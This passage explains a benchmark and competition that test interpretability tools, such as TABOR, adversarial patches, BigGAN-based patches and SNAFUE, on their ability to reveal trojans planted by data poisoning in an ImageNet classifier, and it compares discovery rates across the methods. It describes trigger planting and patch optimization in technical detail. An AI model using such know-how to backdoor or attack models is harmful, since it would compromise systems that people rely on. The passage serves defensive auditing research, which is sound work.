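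- on masks that hide the main object, which the program tests by cutting out the masked area and checking that the classifier still recognizes the photograph;
- on triggers that fail to produce the target class when they appear alone on an empty background.

These penalties suit the triggers Guo and colleagues had in mind, simple shapes or symbols in a corner of the image. Casper and colleagues, however, placed their patches at random, and a trigger such as a fork can be the main object in a photograph. The last penalty also conflicts with trojans that depend on a source class, because the network is not supposed to classify a strawberry patch on an empty background as "goose". Casper and colleagues describe TABOR's additions only as terms on the size and norm of the trigger, so it is unclear how much the other penalties affected their results.

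In its own trials, TABOR reconstructed a detailed trigger less accurately than a simple one. Guo and colleagues trained networks on 50 ImageNet classes and planted either a black square or the Firefox logo, in sizes from 20 × 20 to 100 × 100 pixels. They scored how well the reconstructed mask overlapped the real one from 0 to 1, penalizing both stray and missing area. The ten scores for each shape average 0.64 for the square and 0.21 for the logo. For the largest logo in the bottom left corner, 95% of the reconstruction lay on the logo, but the reconstruction covered only 9% of it. The score ignores colour, so even a perfect score would not guarantee a recognizable picture.

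Casper and colleagues first reproduced the published results on small triggers and then tuned the settings for their own trojans. For style trojans, which affect the whole photograph, they used a mask with the same value at every pixel and relaxed the penalties so that the pattern could cover the full image.

A uniform mask blends one fixed picture into every photograph. Style transfer repaints each photograph according to its own layout, so the pixels that change in a picture of a teapot are not the ones that change in a picture of a dog, and no single pattern Δ can reproduce the effect. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) make the same criticism of reconstruction methods in general, observing that these methods assume a static pattern of pixels and fail to detect models with style triggers.

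Three of TABOR's four highest scores were on style trojans, where Casper and colleagues suspect that forced choice inflated some of its results. Its mean over the other nine trojans is 13%, which is what guessing would give. Only the strawberry, at 47%, stands out among those nine, and even there TABOR's images look like noise. Casper and colleagues list TABOR and the two Fourier versions as unsuccessful, and the scores support this.

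### Newer visualization methods

Later visualization methods produce much clearer images of ordinary classes. MACO, from 2023, uses the Fourier parameterization but fixes the strength of every wave at a value typical of natural images, so the search can only shift the waves and cannot build up speckle. VITAL uses real photographs of the class. It records the distribution of each channel's responses to 50 photographs, averages these distributions across the photographs, and adjusts a new image until its responses match the averages.

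VITAL images are much clearer than those from the older methods, MACO and Fourier. *VITAL* tested this by using CLIP to classify each image into one of all 1,000 classes. For an ordinary ResNet-50, CLIP was right for 67% of VITAL images, 13% of MACO images and 7% of Fourier images, compared with 69% of real photographs. People did better than CLIP with the older images. In a small study with 42 participants and four classes, they answered correctly 100% of the time with VITAL images, 93% with MACO and 90% with Fourier.

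None of these networks had planted flaws. No published test of MACO or VITAL on planted trojans seems to exist, although another recent method, Prototype Generation, was an entry in the 2024 competition based on this benchmark. The clearer images are therefore not yet evidence that either method would help an auditor, since an image can show the cicada class clearly without helping to find the fork.

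MACO still maximizes the classifier's response, so a trigger could appear in its images. Whether one appeared in VITAL's images would depend heavily on the reference photographs. When the experimenters added 5, 10 and 20 photographs of other classes to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy on the generated images fell from 67% to 61%, 56% and 47%, while the ResNet-50 still assigned more than 99% of them to the intended class. The reference photographs clearly shape what a person sees, so if an auditor used clean photographs of cicadas, little in the objective would favour drawing a fork.

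In the poisoned training set, images labelled "cicada" would include about 850 relabelled images with forks and roughly 1,300 of real cicadas, so a random sample of 50 would include about 20 with a fork. VITAL might well draw a fork from those 50 photographs, but an auditor who had them could find the fork by looking through them.

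## Adversarial patches, image generators and searches for natural images

The benchmark's other four methods make a patch of fixed size that should make the classifier predict the target class wherever the patch appears in a photograph. An adversarial patch is a grid of pixels that the search can colour freely. Two methods draw the patch with an image generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures. SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings) uses generated patches to find real photographs that affect the classifier similarly.

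The table gives the four methods' discovery rates in Casper and colleagues' surveys, in percent.

| Trigger | Adversarial patch | Perturbed generator | Fine-tuned generator | SNAFUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | 26 | 62 | 71 | 34 |
| Clownfish | 54 | 93 | 10 | 67 |
| Green star | 63 | 37 | 16 | 4 |
| Strawberry | 49 | 10 | 69 | 9 |
| Jaguar | 22 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Elephant skin | 3 | 16 | 43 | 8 |
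| Jellybeans | 33 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Wood grain | 14 | 26 | 3 | 21 |
| Fork | 90 | 98 | 1 | 71 |
| Apple | 1 | 61 | 96 | 97 |
| Sandwich | 3 | 99 | 100 | 96 |
| Donut | 6 | 61 | 86 | 45 |
| Mean | 30 | 47 | 42 | 39 |

### The adversarial patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a sticker that an attacker could print and place in any scene without knowing what else the scene contained. Let A(p, x, l, t) be the picture that results from rotating or rescaling the patch p by a transformation t and pasting it over the photograph x at the location l. The search looks for the patch that maximizes

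average over x, l and t of log P(target class | A(p, x, l, t))

At each step, the program takes a batch of photographs, picks a random location and transformation for each, and averages the resulting gradients for the patch's pixels. Averaging favors patterns that work in many locations and on many photographs. In the benchmark, Casper and colleagues started from random pixels and added a total variation penalty to discourage speckle.

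Because the objective is the logarithm of a probability, the result also depends on what the photographs already show. The softmax formula gives

gradient of log p_target = (1 − p_target) · (gradient of z_target) − Σ_k p_k · (gradient of z_k)

where the sum runs over the other 999 classes. Suppose the network assigns a photograph a 90% probability of "red wolf" and almost none of "goose". The goose logit then has a weight of about 1 and the wolf logit a weight of −0.9, so lowering the wolf's score counts nearly as much as raising the goose's. Part of the finished patch may therefore serve only to cancel out the wolf, which tells an auditor nothing about the trojan.

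The advantage of using a photograph is that it includes the wolf that the strawberry trojan needs. Among participants who saw adversarial patches, 49% picked the strawberry, compared with 1% for target CPPN, which had to start from noise. There was no such benefit for the green star trojan, which needs a wallet. The adversarial patch scored 63% on it and target CPPN scored 73%.

Brown and colleagues trained one patch for the class "toaster" on five ImageNet networks at once. One of these networks classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence, but as "toaster" with 99% confidence after they printed the patch as a sticker and put it on the table. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted into photographs as a control, worked far less well. They argue that an ImageNet photograph has only one correct label even when it shows several objects, so a network learns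 to pick out the most salient one, and a patch can be more salient to the network than any real object.

That suits an attacker, but an auditor needs a patch that a person can recognize, and the objective doesn't reward recognizability. A planted trigger should be one good solution, since it already works on most photographs, but abstract patterns may work as well or better. The scores for natural feature trojans suggest that the optimization often produced abstract patterns instead of the trigger. Only 1% of participants picked the apple, 3% the sandwich and 6% the donut, all below chance. However, 90% picked the fork, perhaps because it was the only answer with prongs.

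### Searching inside an image generator

A search can produce recognizable images by adjusting the inputs of an image generator instead of pixels. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) applied this idea to activation maximization. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) applied it to patches for ImageNet classifiers.

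Their generator is BigGAN, which its developers trained on ImageNet photographs together with a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from photographs, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for photographs. To make an image, the generator passes a list of random numbers through a series of layers. The outputs of its inner layers are called latents. Casper and colleagues leave the generator's weights alone and add a perturbation δ to the latents of one layer. They also found that small changes to the generator's input improved the results. The search minimizes

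average over x, l and t of cross-entropy(C(A(G(δ), x, l, t)), target class) + penalties

where G(δ) is the patch that the perturbed generator draws and C is the classifier under attack. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the target class's probability, so apart from the penalties this is the adversarial patch objective with a different image parameterization.

The generator acts as a strong prior, meaning that it makes some images much easier to reach than others. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch's pixels, and let J be the matrix that records how much each pixel changes when each latent changes. A step of size ε changes the latents by −ε · Jᵀg, and this changes the patch by approximately

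−ε · J · Jᵀ · g

The matrix J appears twice, as the scale s(f) does in a Fourier parameterization. Patterns grow quickly if the latents produce them easily, and drop out if the latents cannot produce them. BigGAN favours patterns that its layers learned from photographs to draw, such as fur or the rim of a plate. Changing a few latents may be enough to draw a sandwich, because the later layers coordinate the pixels.

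Casper and colleagues tested the generator's contribution by removing parts of their method and comparing seven versions. For each version, they generated patches for random target classes until they had 250 that the network did not assign to the target class when given the patch alone. They then pasted each patch into 100 photographs. The version with no generator and no penalties beyond total variation, which is essentially Brown and colleagues' method, was the least effective at fooling the network. Optimizing pixels directly can produce any image that the generator can, so the generator must have helped by making good patches easier to find.

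In the benchmark, people's scores on the four natural feature trojans averaged 80% with the perturbed generator and 25% with the adversarial patch. On the four patch trojans, the averages were nearly equal, at 51% and 48%. In his 2024 thesis, *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper singles out synthesis methods that use latent representations as more effective, but in this comparison almost all of the advantage comes from natural feature trojans.

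The generator's training data may explain this. ImageNet has many photographs of food and very few of emojis, so BigGAN should draw a donut more easily than a smiley. The type of trigger may also matter, because a patch is a fixed picture that a pixel search can approximate directly, while no single pattern of pixels corresponds to "sandwich". Four trojans of each type are too few to tell these explanations apart.

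### Keeping the patch from looking like the target class

A generator makes patches more realistic, but a realistic patch for "cicada" may simply show a cicada. Casper and colleagues therefore developed penalties for what they call disguised patches, which should look like something definite other than the target class. Written for a patch a, the full penalty is

λ₁ · TV(a) + λ₂ · D(a) + λ₃ · H(a) − λ₄ · cross-entropy(C′(a), target class)

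TV is total variation. D is high when BigGAN's discriminator classifies the patch as generated. H is the entropy of the output of a second classifier, C′. It is high when C′ spreads its probability over many classes, so minimising it favours patches that clearly resemble some class. The last term has a minus sign, so the total falls as C′ becomes less likely to classify the patch as the target class.

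The last term matters for finding trojans because it makes the search favor a fork over a cicada, which maximizing the logit alone does not do. This works only if C′ does not have the trojan, because a poisoned C′ would classify many forks as cicadas and the search would avoid those too. Casper and colleagues allow C′ to be the classifier under attack, but in their experiments they used separate networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which gave patches that were easier to interpret.

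A patch's disguise can fail in a way that misleads people who inspect it. One patch by Casper and colleagues has "pufferfish" as its target class but clearly shows a crane, and the network classifies it as a crane when it fills the whole image. The crane also has a pufferfish's colours and markings. Casper and colleagues suggest that when the patch shrinks to its working size, the crane's fine details fade and the pufferfish markings become more prominent. If so, an auditor who examined the enlarged patch would wrongly conclude that the network confuses cranes with pufferfish, when it was responding to something much closer to a pufferfish.

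### Testing an interpretation with a real object

The crane illustrates a general problem with synthesized images. A patch that fools the network may show a recognizable object, but the network may be responding to some less visible property of the patch. When Casper and colleagues pasted in real photographs of the target class instead, the network gave that class an average probability of 0.24%, only slightly above the 0.1% expected from an even spread over 1,000 classes. Successful patches must therefore contain something that ordinary pictures of the target class do not.

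The effect, at least, does not depend on exact pixel values. Casper and colleagues made 100 disguised patches, printed the ten best and photographed each beside nine everyday objects. The target class still received an average probability of 31%, more than half the patches' effect on digital images. But results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, and the average does not show which visible feature was responsible.

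A copy/paste attack tests an auditor's interpretation of a patch. The auditor names the object the patch seems to show, pastes a natural image of that object into another photograph, and checks whether the classifier makes the predicted mistake. In one example, patches optimized to make bees look like flies contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light. The network classified a photograph of a bee correctly with 55% confidence, but pasting in a picture of a traffic light changed the classification to "fly" with 97% confidence.

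These tests were a proof of concept. A person chose the objects and could try up to ten natural images for most of the attacks. The published examples are the six photographs out of 50 on which each attack worked best. An attempt to make traffic lights look like flies failed. Still, the bee example tested a prediction that could have been wrong, so it is better evidence than a patch that merely looks like a traffic light.

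The patches also depended on the source class, so those that made the network classify bees as flies differed from those that did the same for traffic lights. Casper and colleagues generated ordinary feature visualizations of the class "fly" and found little that resembled a traffic light. Another successful attack used blue objects to make the network classify Indian elephants as African ones, and visualizations of the two elephant classes did not show this either. An image that maximizes the "fly" logit shows what the network associates with flies, whereas a patch for bees shows what has to be added to an image of a bee to get it classified as a fly. The comparison is informal because Casper and colleagues judged the images themselves.

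### Fine-tuning the generator

Perturbing latents gives one patch per search. For the benchmark, Casper and colleagues introduced a variant that changes the generator's weights θ instead, so that every random input u produces a patch meant to fool the classifier. In outline, training minimizes

average over u, x, l and t of cross-entropy(C(A(G_θ(u), x, l, t)), target class)

After fine-tuning, the generator can produce each new patch in one pass, without a new search, so producing hundreds and keeping the best takes little compute. A modified version, RFLA-Gen2, later took part in the competition that Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*.

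The two generator methods started with the same kind of network and had nearly the same goal, but people recognized very different triggers in their images. For the fork trojan, 98% of participants picked the fork from the perturbed generator's images and 1% from the fine-tuned generator's. The scores were 93% and 10% for the clownfish, but 10% and 69% for the strawberry. The two methods' means differ by only 6 points. If the twelve trojans are a sample, the standard error of that difference is about 13 points, so these results don't show that either method is better in general.

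The fine-tuning objective may explain some of the misses, because it rewards patches for fooling the classifier but not for differing from one another. If drawing cicadas is an easy way to make the classifier output "cicada", the generator could learn to draw a cicada from every random input, and sampling more patches would never reveal a fork. The perturbed generator can also produce the wrong feature, but running separate searches gives it more chances to find the right one. Fine-tuning also changes the weights BigGAN learned from photographs, which can weaken the prior that made the images recognizable.

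Neither explanation accounts for the trojans on which the fine-tuned generator did better, such as the apple (96% against 61%). An auditor using only one of these methods could not have known in advance which triggers it would miss.

### How SNAFUE chooses photographs

Copy/paste attacks show that the classifier responds to a natural image, but finding one required human interpretation and then trial and error. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) introduced SNAFUE, which automates the search so that a person only looks at the photographs it returns. The method assumes that a photograph may fool the network if the network represents it in much the same way as a successful synthetic patch.

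Casper and colleagues start the search with synthetic patches, which they make by perturbing BigGAN, with a penalty for resembling the target class. By default, they make 30 and keep the ten that fool the classifier best. They then look for replacements among natural images, which need no labels. They report using 265,457 natural images, but the collections they list add up to about 20,000 fewer: 50,000 ImageNet validation images, 100,000 from a smaller version of ImageNet, and about 95,000 from two collections of surfaces, textures, objects and scenes.

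The program passes every candidate and every synthetic patch through the classifier under study and records the penultimate layer's activations, all non-negative, as the image's embedding. The candidates' embeddings don't depend on the target class, so the program computes them only once for each network.

The ten patches probably share the features that fool the classifier and differ in incidental ones. Casper and colleagues therefore give each neuron j a weight based on its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation s_j of its activation over the ten patches divided by the mean m_j:

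w_j = 1 − s_j / m_j, or 0 if s_j / m_j is greater than 1

A neuron with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a coefficient of variation of 0.25 and gets a weight of 0.75. It responds similarly to all the patches. A neuron with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a coefficient of 1.5 and gets a weight of 0. It probably responds strongly to one or two patches and hardly at all to the rest.

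Each patch i also gets a weight for its success, where d_i is the average amount by which it raises the target class's probability:

h_i = (d_i − d_min) / (d_max − d_min)

If three patches raise the probability by 0.6, 0.35 and 0.1, their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0. The program multiplies each patch's embedding by the neuron weights and by the patch's own weight. It then compares the result v with each candidate's embedding u by cosine similarity:

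similarity = (u · v) / (|u| · |v|)

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two embeddings and ignores their lengths. Multiplying an embedding by a success weight of 0.5 therefore leaves the similarity unchanged, because it halves both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Under the published formulas, the only effect of the success weighting, h, is to remove the least successful patch, whose weight is always 0.

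Besides discounting unreliable neurons, the neuron weights make SNAFUE favour photographs that activate the neurons the patches share and activate little else. For example, if a patch's activations for the two neurons above equal their means, its weighted embedding is (0.8 × 0.75, 0.2 × 0), or (0.6, 0). A photograph with activations (0.9, 0.1) has a similarity of 0.99 to the patch, while one with activations (0.9, 0.9) has a similarity of 0.71. Although the second neuron has a weight of 0 in the patch, its activation makes the photograph's embedding longer, which lowers the similarity.

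The program then discards any candidate if the classifier's ten most likely labels for it include the target class, since it would be unsurprising for a photograph of a cicada to work as a patch for "cicada". It selects the 300 remaining candidates most similar to any of the synthetic patches, pastes each at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class, and keeps the ten candidates that most increase the target class's probability.

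Narrowing the candidates to 300 by similarity cuts the number of classifier runs from over 13 million to 15,000, with each candidate tested on 50 photographs. Making the synthetic patches takes most of the computation. In a trial on 100 random pairs of classes, Casper and colleagues found that using anywhere from 4 to 64 synthetic patches gave photographs of about the same quality, which they attribute to redundancy among the patches. SNAFUE can therefore run on very few patches, but making more of them may not uncover a second flaw in the same class.

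### What SNAFUE finds and misses

SNAFUE scored 97% on the apple, 96% on the sandwich and 71% on the fork. Its results largely follow those of the perturbed generator, which it uses to make its synthetic patches. Across the twelve trojans, the correlation between the two methods' scores is 0.86, compared with 0.29 between the two generator methods. If the synthetic patches do not contain the trigger, the search for similar photographs is unlikely to find it. The apple is a partial exception, because SNAFUE scored 36 points higher than the perturbed generator. The generated patches may have contained enough of an apple for the network to match them with real ones, but not enough for many people to recognize.

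SNAFUE is also limited to the objects in its candidate collection, which may explain the 4% score on the green star. The 9% score on the strawberry needs another explanation, because the candidates include ImageNet's validation images and ImageNet has a strawberry class. The trigger is one particular picture of a strawberry, and other strawberries may not have the same effect on the network.

SNAFUE can miss a trigger even when the exact image is in the collection. Casper and colleagues repeated the experiment with the four patch triggers among the candidates, and SNAFUE returned the right one among its ten images in only two cases. Each trigger works on at least 92% of images, so any that reached the final 300 should have done well in the last test. SNAFUE probably dropped the other two earlier, either because their embeddings were not similar enough to those of the synthetic patches or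 because the filter removed them.

The filter may explain the missing triggers. It removes photographs that resemble the target class, but it relies on the suspect classifier to identify them. A poisoned network treats a smiley emoji as strong evidence of a bullfrog, so "bullfrog" may be among its ten most likely labels for a picture of the emoji alone. The filter would then discard the trigger because the trojan works. It could also discard photographs of forks, though the 71% score shows that enough evidence of the fork survived. Casper and colleagues do not report which step removed the missing triggers. An auditor who had a classifier without the trojan could avoid the problem by using it for the filtering.

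The filter can also let through images that it should remove. In a search for patches that make the classifier label hippopotamuses as Indian elephants, SNAFUE returned photographs of African elephants. The photographs passed the filter because the classifier distinguished the two species well enough, but they reveal no surprising association.

Other results are hard to interpret even when the photographs do fool the network. In one example from Casper and colleagues, the ten images chosen as patches to make the network label damselflies as dragonflies had no visible theme. In another, for making it label one brown dog breed (the redbone) as another (the vizsla), the images had too many themes: brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass each appeared in several of them. Real photographs avoid the artefacts of optimization, but choosing ten from more than 200,000 is still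 strong selection and can favour a property that nobody notices. An auditor could test which feature matters by pasting in brown fur without eyes, or grass without a dog.

Casper and colleagues also tried to automate the last step, in which a person describes what the photographs have in common. They used one model to caption each image and asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to summarize the captions. This worked for a set of cats and a set of children. But ChatGPT described a set of black and white birds as birds in various settings, leaving out the colours that seemed to matter, and it reported no common theme for a set of objects with parallel lines. Captions name objects, so a summary of them is likely to miss a flaw that depends on a colour or pattern. Current models can examine all ten photographs without relying on captions, but they would still need to test which shared features affect the classifier.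 The search that Casper and colleagues ran across all 1,000 ImageNet classes for flaws that nobody had planted requires the same kind of test.

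## Results across methods and trojan types

On the podcast AXRP (2023), Casper said the synthesis methods ranged from "very non-useful to useful almost half the time". A method's usefulness depended heavily on the type of trojan. The table shows the discovery rates that Casper and colleagues published, in percent, averaged over the four trojans of each type. Guessing would give 12.5%.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All twelve |
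|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Inner Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Target Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Target CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Perturbed generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Fine-tuned generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Average of the nine | 33 | 14 | 40 | 29 |
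| All nine shown together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The clearest result is that every method failed on style trojans, with none reaching 50% on any of them. The best methods did well on patch and natural feature trojans.

### Weak trojans that people found

Participants found natural feature trojans most often, although these trojans worked least reliably. They changed the label of 37% of validation images on average, compared with 95% for patch trojans and 94% for style trojans.

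The nine methods averaged higher on natural features than on patches only because of the three that use an image generator. Those three averaged 76% on natural features and 40% on patches, while the other six averaged 22% and 30%. The mix of trojans also favoured natural features. All of the natural feature trojans work on any image, but two of the four patches work on only one source class, which should make them harder to find. On the other two patches, the nine methods averaged 43%, slightly more than on natural features. The benchmark is therefore poor evidence that natural features are generally easier to find than patches.

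The fork trojan shows that a trojan can work on a minority of images and still be easy to find. Its success rate is measured on ordinary photographs, where the fork may be small or half hidden, but a synthesis tool can produce an image with a large, fully visible fork.

The amount of poisoned data probably helped too. The benchmark's triggers were rare in the dataset as a whole but common within their target classes. If the poisoning rates apply to each trojan separately, about 40% of the training images labelled "cicada" contained a fork, and about 25% of those labelled "bullfrog" had the smiley emoji. A trigger that appeared in only 1% of its target class's images might be much harder to find. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, told Casper he was not sure he should have expected synthesis to find trojans at all, since the obvious way to raise a class's score is to draw its ordinary features.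 Casper agreed that synthesis is probably still too limited to detect the most insidious failures, because its searches are not exhaustive.

### The fork trojan, method by method

The fork trojan shows how much the choice of method matters. All the methods used the same network and target class, "cicada", and all the participants chose from the same eight words.

TABOR's output was close to noise, and 1% of participants picked the fork. With the two Fourier versions of feature visualization, 6% and 10% picked it, so an auditor using any of these three methods would have had no reason to suspect forks.

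With a CPPN storing the image, the scores rose to 39% for inner neurons and 83% for the "cicada" logit. The adversarial patch scored 90%, and the perturbed generator scored highest, at 98%.

SNAFUE scored 71% with real photographs. People recognized forks less often in photographs than in synthesized patches, perhaps because photographs of forks tend to include other tableware, and "bowl" was one of the wrong answers.

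The fine-tuned generator scored 1% on the fork. Random guessing would produce a score that low only about one time in 40,000, so the generator's images must have looked more like something else on the list. The method had the second-highest average in the benchmark, but an auditor who relied on it would almost certainly have missed the fork.

When participants saw all 90 images together, 88% picked the fork. Fifty of those images came from the five methods that scored 39% or less on their own, so most participants evidently ignored them.

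### Showing all the images together

The combined survey averaged 49% over the twelve trojans, the highest score in the benchmark, and the perturbed generator alone averaged 47%. Casper and colleagues conclude that combinations of methods are the best overall, but note that the margin is not statistically significant. The unrounded difference is 1.3 percentage points. Its standard error is about 1.5 points from the choice of participants alone, and about 5 points if the twelve trojans are treated as a sample of those that somebody might have planted.

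Combining methods more clearly helps an auditor who doesn't know which method will work. The next table compares the combined survey with the nine separate ones. All values are percentages except in the column that counts methods.

| Trigger | Average of the nine | Best single method | Methods above 50% | All nine together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | 39 | 97 | 3 | 70 |
| Clownfish | 47 | 93 | 5 | 73 |
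| Green star | 26 | 73 | 2 | 55 |
| Strawberry | 22 | 69 | 1 | 35 |
| Jaguar | 18 | 35 | 0 | 12 |
| Elephant skin | 14 | 43 | 0 | 4 |
| Jellybeans | 16 | 45 | 0 | 7 |
| Wood grain | 8 | 26 | 0 | 7 |
| Fork | 44 | 98 | 4 | 88 |
| Apple | 43 | 97 | 4 | 94 |
| Sandwich | 43 | 100 | 3 | 96 |
| Donut | 28 | 86 | 2 | 45 |
| Mean | 29 | 72 | | 49 |

The nine methods had an average discovery rate of 29%. The combined survey beat that average on all eight patch and natural feature trojans, with a lowest score of 35%. Each individual method scored 10% or less on at least one of those eight.

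However, the combined survey also lost information. Choosing the best method for each trojan would have given an average of 72%, though nobody could make that choice without knowing the trigger. That figure is also somewhat inflated, because the highest of nine noisy scores tends to be too high. Still, the losses on some trojans were large. For example, 86% of participants picked the donut when they saw only the fine-tuned generator's ten images, but only 45% did when those images were shown with eighty others.

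The combined score was high when several methods had worked and low when only one or two had. When three or more methods scored above 50%, the combined score was at least 70%. For the strawberry trojan, where only the fine-tuned generator scored above 50%, it was 35%. This is consistent with people choosing the answer that fits the most images.

An auditor could test several guesses instead of settling on one. They could list every object that each method's images seem to show and test each one by pasting it into photographs, so one clear set of images would be enough. For each of the eight patch and natural feature trojans, a majority recognized the trigger from the images of at least one of two methods, target CPPN and the fine-tuned generator. However, this pair was also chosen in hindsight, and the published scores count only correct answers, so they don't show how many false leads an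 auditor would have had to test.

### Why the style trojans stayed hidden

The network had learned the style trojans well, but these are triggered by a style rather than an object, and most of the methods either draw objects or search for them.

Four of the nine methods produce a small patch to paste into a photograph. The patch could show jaguar fur, but the network learned the trojan from whole photographs repainted to look like fur, so a small area of fur may raise the target score only slightly. The other five methods can change the whole image, but TABOR blends one fixed pattern into every photograph, a CPPN has trouble drawing fine textures, and the Fourier parameterization produces fine detail slowly.

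The few style scores well above chance are not very encouraging. TABOR and the two Fourier versions, the least successful methods overall, averaged 19% on styles, while the other six averaged 11%. Methods that revealed almost nothing else are unlikely to be the best at revealing styles, so forced choice probably inflated their scores. In the combined survey, participants picked the right style only 7.5% of the time, about three standard errors below chance.

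The survey may partly explain the low scores for style trojans. A texture is harder to pick out from seven similar pictures than an object with a distinctive outline. In their report on the 2024 competition, Casper and colleagues leave open whether current techniques fail to reveal styles or crowdworkers fail to recognize them. Showing people real photographs repainted in the trigger style, with the same eight answers, could help distinguish these explanations. If people couldn't pick out wood grain even then, no synthesis method could have scored well. The benchmark paper reports no such control.

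Security researchers have met the same difficulty when they only want to know whether a network has a trojan. In their 2022 work on reverse-engineering triggers, Wang and colleagues call triggers of this kind feature-space triggers and describe each as a function that transforms every image differently. They tested TABOR on small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, using 20 trojaned and 20 clean networks for each kind of trojan. TABOR classified 93% of the networks correctly when the trigger was a patch, 55% when it applied a colour filter, and 50%, the same as random guessing, when it warped the image or varied with the input.

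Their own method searches among the network's inner features. Let A be the part of the network that turns an image into the features of the last convolutional layer, and B the part that turns those features into a label. They observed that images with the trigger give some of these features nearly the same values, whatever else the images show. The search therefore looks for a transformation F, stored as a small image-to-image network, and a mask m over the features that together minimize

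loss(B((1 − m) · A(x) + m · t), target class)

where t is the average of m · A(F(x)) over clean photographs. In other words, overwriting a few features with the values that F produces should be enough to change the label. Constraints keep the mask small, keep the masked features similar from one photograph to the next, and keep F(x) close to x.

This method classified 93% to 95% of the networks correctly on the same three kinds of feature-space trigger. It might also help people identify a style by letting them compare a photograph before and after F changes it, but Wang and colleagues measured only detection and removal, not whether anybody could name the trigger. Requiring F(x) to stay close to x also suits subtle triggers better than conspicuous ones such as wood grain. Mirzaei (2025) reports in *DISTIL Data Free Inversion of Suspicious Trojan Inputs via Latent Diffusion* that reconstructing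 triggers by optimizing pixels still often produces adversarial noise instead of the true trigger, even though newer methods use information from feature space.

### CLIP in place of survey participants

CLIP was an unreliable substitute for people. Its average confidence in the correct answer ranged from 6% to 21% across the nine methods, while people's scores ranged from 12% to 47%. Over all methods and trojans, its confidence averaged 13%, about the same as spreading it evenly over the eight answers.

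That average depends heavily on two triggers, the clownfish and the sandwich, which account for more than half of CLIP's total confidence in correct answers. CLIP's confidence averaged 7% on the other ten trojans. Its confidence in the fork never exceeded 5% for any method, even though at least 70% of people recognized the fork in images from four methods.

CLIP gave "sandwich" a confidence of at least 63% for five methods, but people did well with only three. For at least two of CLIP's five, no more than 29% of people picked "sandwich". CLIP may score "sandwich" above the other seven answers when an image is unclear, in which case its high score is not evidence that the images show a sandwich.

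The scores are also hard to interpret because Casper and colleagues multiplied CLIP's similarities by a constant before applying the softmax. If the constant is 100, an answer whose similarity is just 0.02 higher than another's gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the confidence. Small biases towards one answer can therefore cause large differences in the score.

Casper and colleagues conclude that human trials are the best standard until automatic evaluation improves, and the 2024 competition again scored each method with 100 people. Vision-language models have improved greatly since then, and one may well be a better judge than CLIP. An experimenter could check this by comparing a model's scores with the published human scores. A good substitute for human judges would recognize the fork in the perturbed generator's images but not in the fine-tuned generator's. The experimenter would also need new trojans,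 because a recent model may have learned the twelve triggers from the published paper.

### Attribution maps on images that contain the trigger

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained the trigger, which gave these methods an advantage. Ten use gradients to estimate how much each pixel affects the output. The other six change parts of the image and measure the effect on the output. The test used only patch trojans, planted in a ResNet-50 and in VGG-19, an older network.

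For each of 100 images with a trigger patch, every method produced a map of scores between −1 and 1. Casper and colleagues compared it with a mask that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, using the Pearson correlation:

r = covariance(map, mask) / (standard deviation of map × standard deviation of mask)

The baseline was an edge detector, which marks abrupt changes in the image without using the network. A method that fails to beat it is no better at locating the trigger than a method that ignores the classifier.

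Only occlusion, which covers one region of the image at a time and records how much the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not. Occlusion suits this test because covering a compact patch disables the trojan. It has known difficulties with very small features, very large ones and sets of features. For example, covering one of two smiley emojis in a photograph might change nothing, because the other would still trigger the trojan.

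A map with a low correlation can still be useful. A map that highlighted a quarter of the patch and nothing else would have a correlation of only 0.48, but it would show a person where the trigger is.

The choice of measure also affects which baselines a method beats. *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the same paper, used the average absolute difference between map and mask. On that measure, most methods usually beat the edge detector but almost always lost to a blank map. Suppose a map scores 0.5 on the patch and 0.1 everywhere else. It correlates perfectly with the mask, but its average difference is 0.13, compared with 0.08 for a blank map. Occlusion stood out on both measures, so its success is the most reliable of these results.

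Casper and colleagues conclude that feature synthesis tools "do more with less" than attribution tools. This is fair regarding what each needs, since people recognized several triggers from synthesized images without seeing a photograph that contained them. But no score compares the two directly, because people judged the synthesized images, while the attribution maps were scored with a formula.

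On AXRP, Casper thought attribution was more promising for establishing accountability after a known decision than for finding new flaws. For example, it might show whether a hiring system had relied on an applicant's race. In that case, the input is already available, and the question is which part of it affected the decision.

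## The 2024 competition: new methods and four secret trojans

In the original benchmark, people found at most 49% of the triggers on average, and only when they saw the images from all nine methods together. Casper and colleagues challenged entrants to beat that figure in a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants could study the same trojaned ResNet-50 from September 2023 to March 2024.

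For each of the twelve known trojans, an entrant submitted ten images or captions, with code to reproduce them. The organizers then ran the same survey with 100 contractors. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the competition's web page, gives the order of finish:

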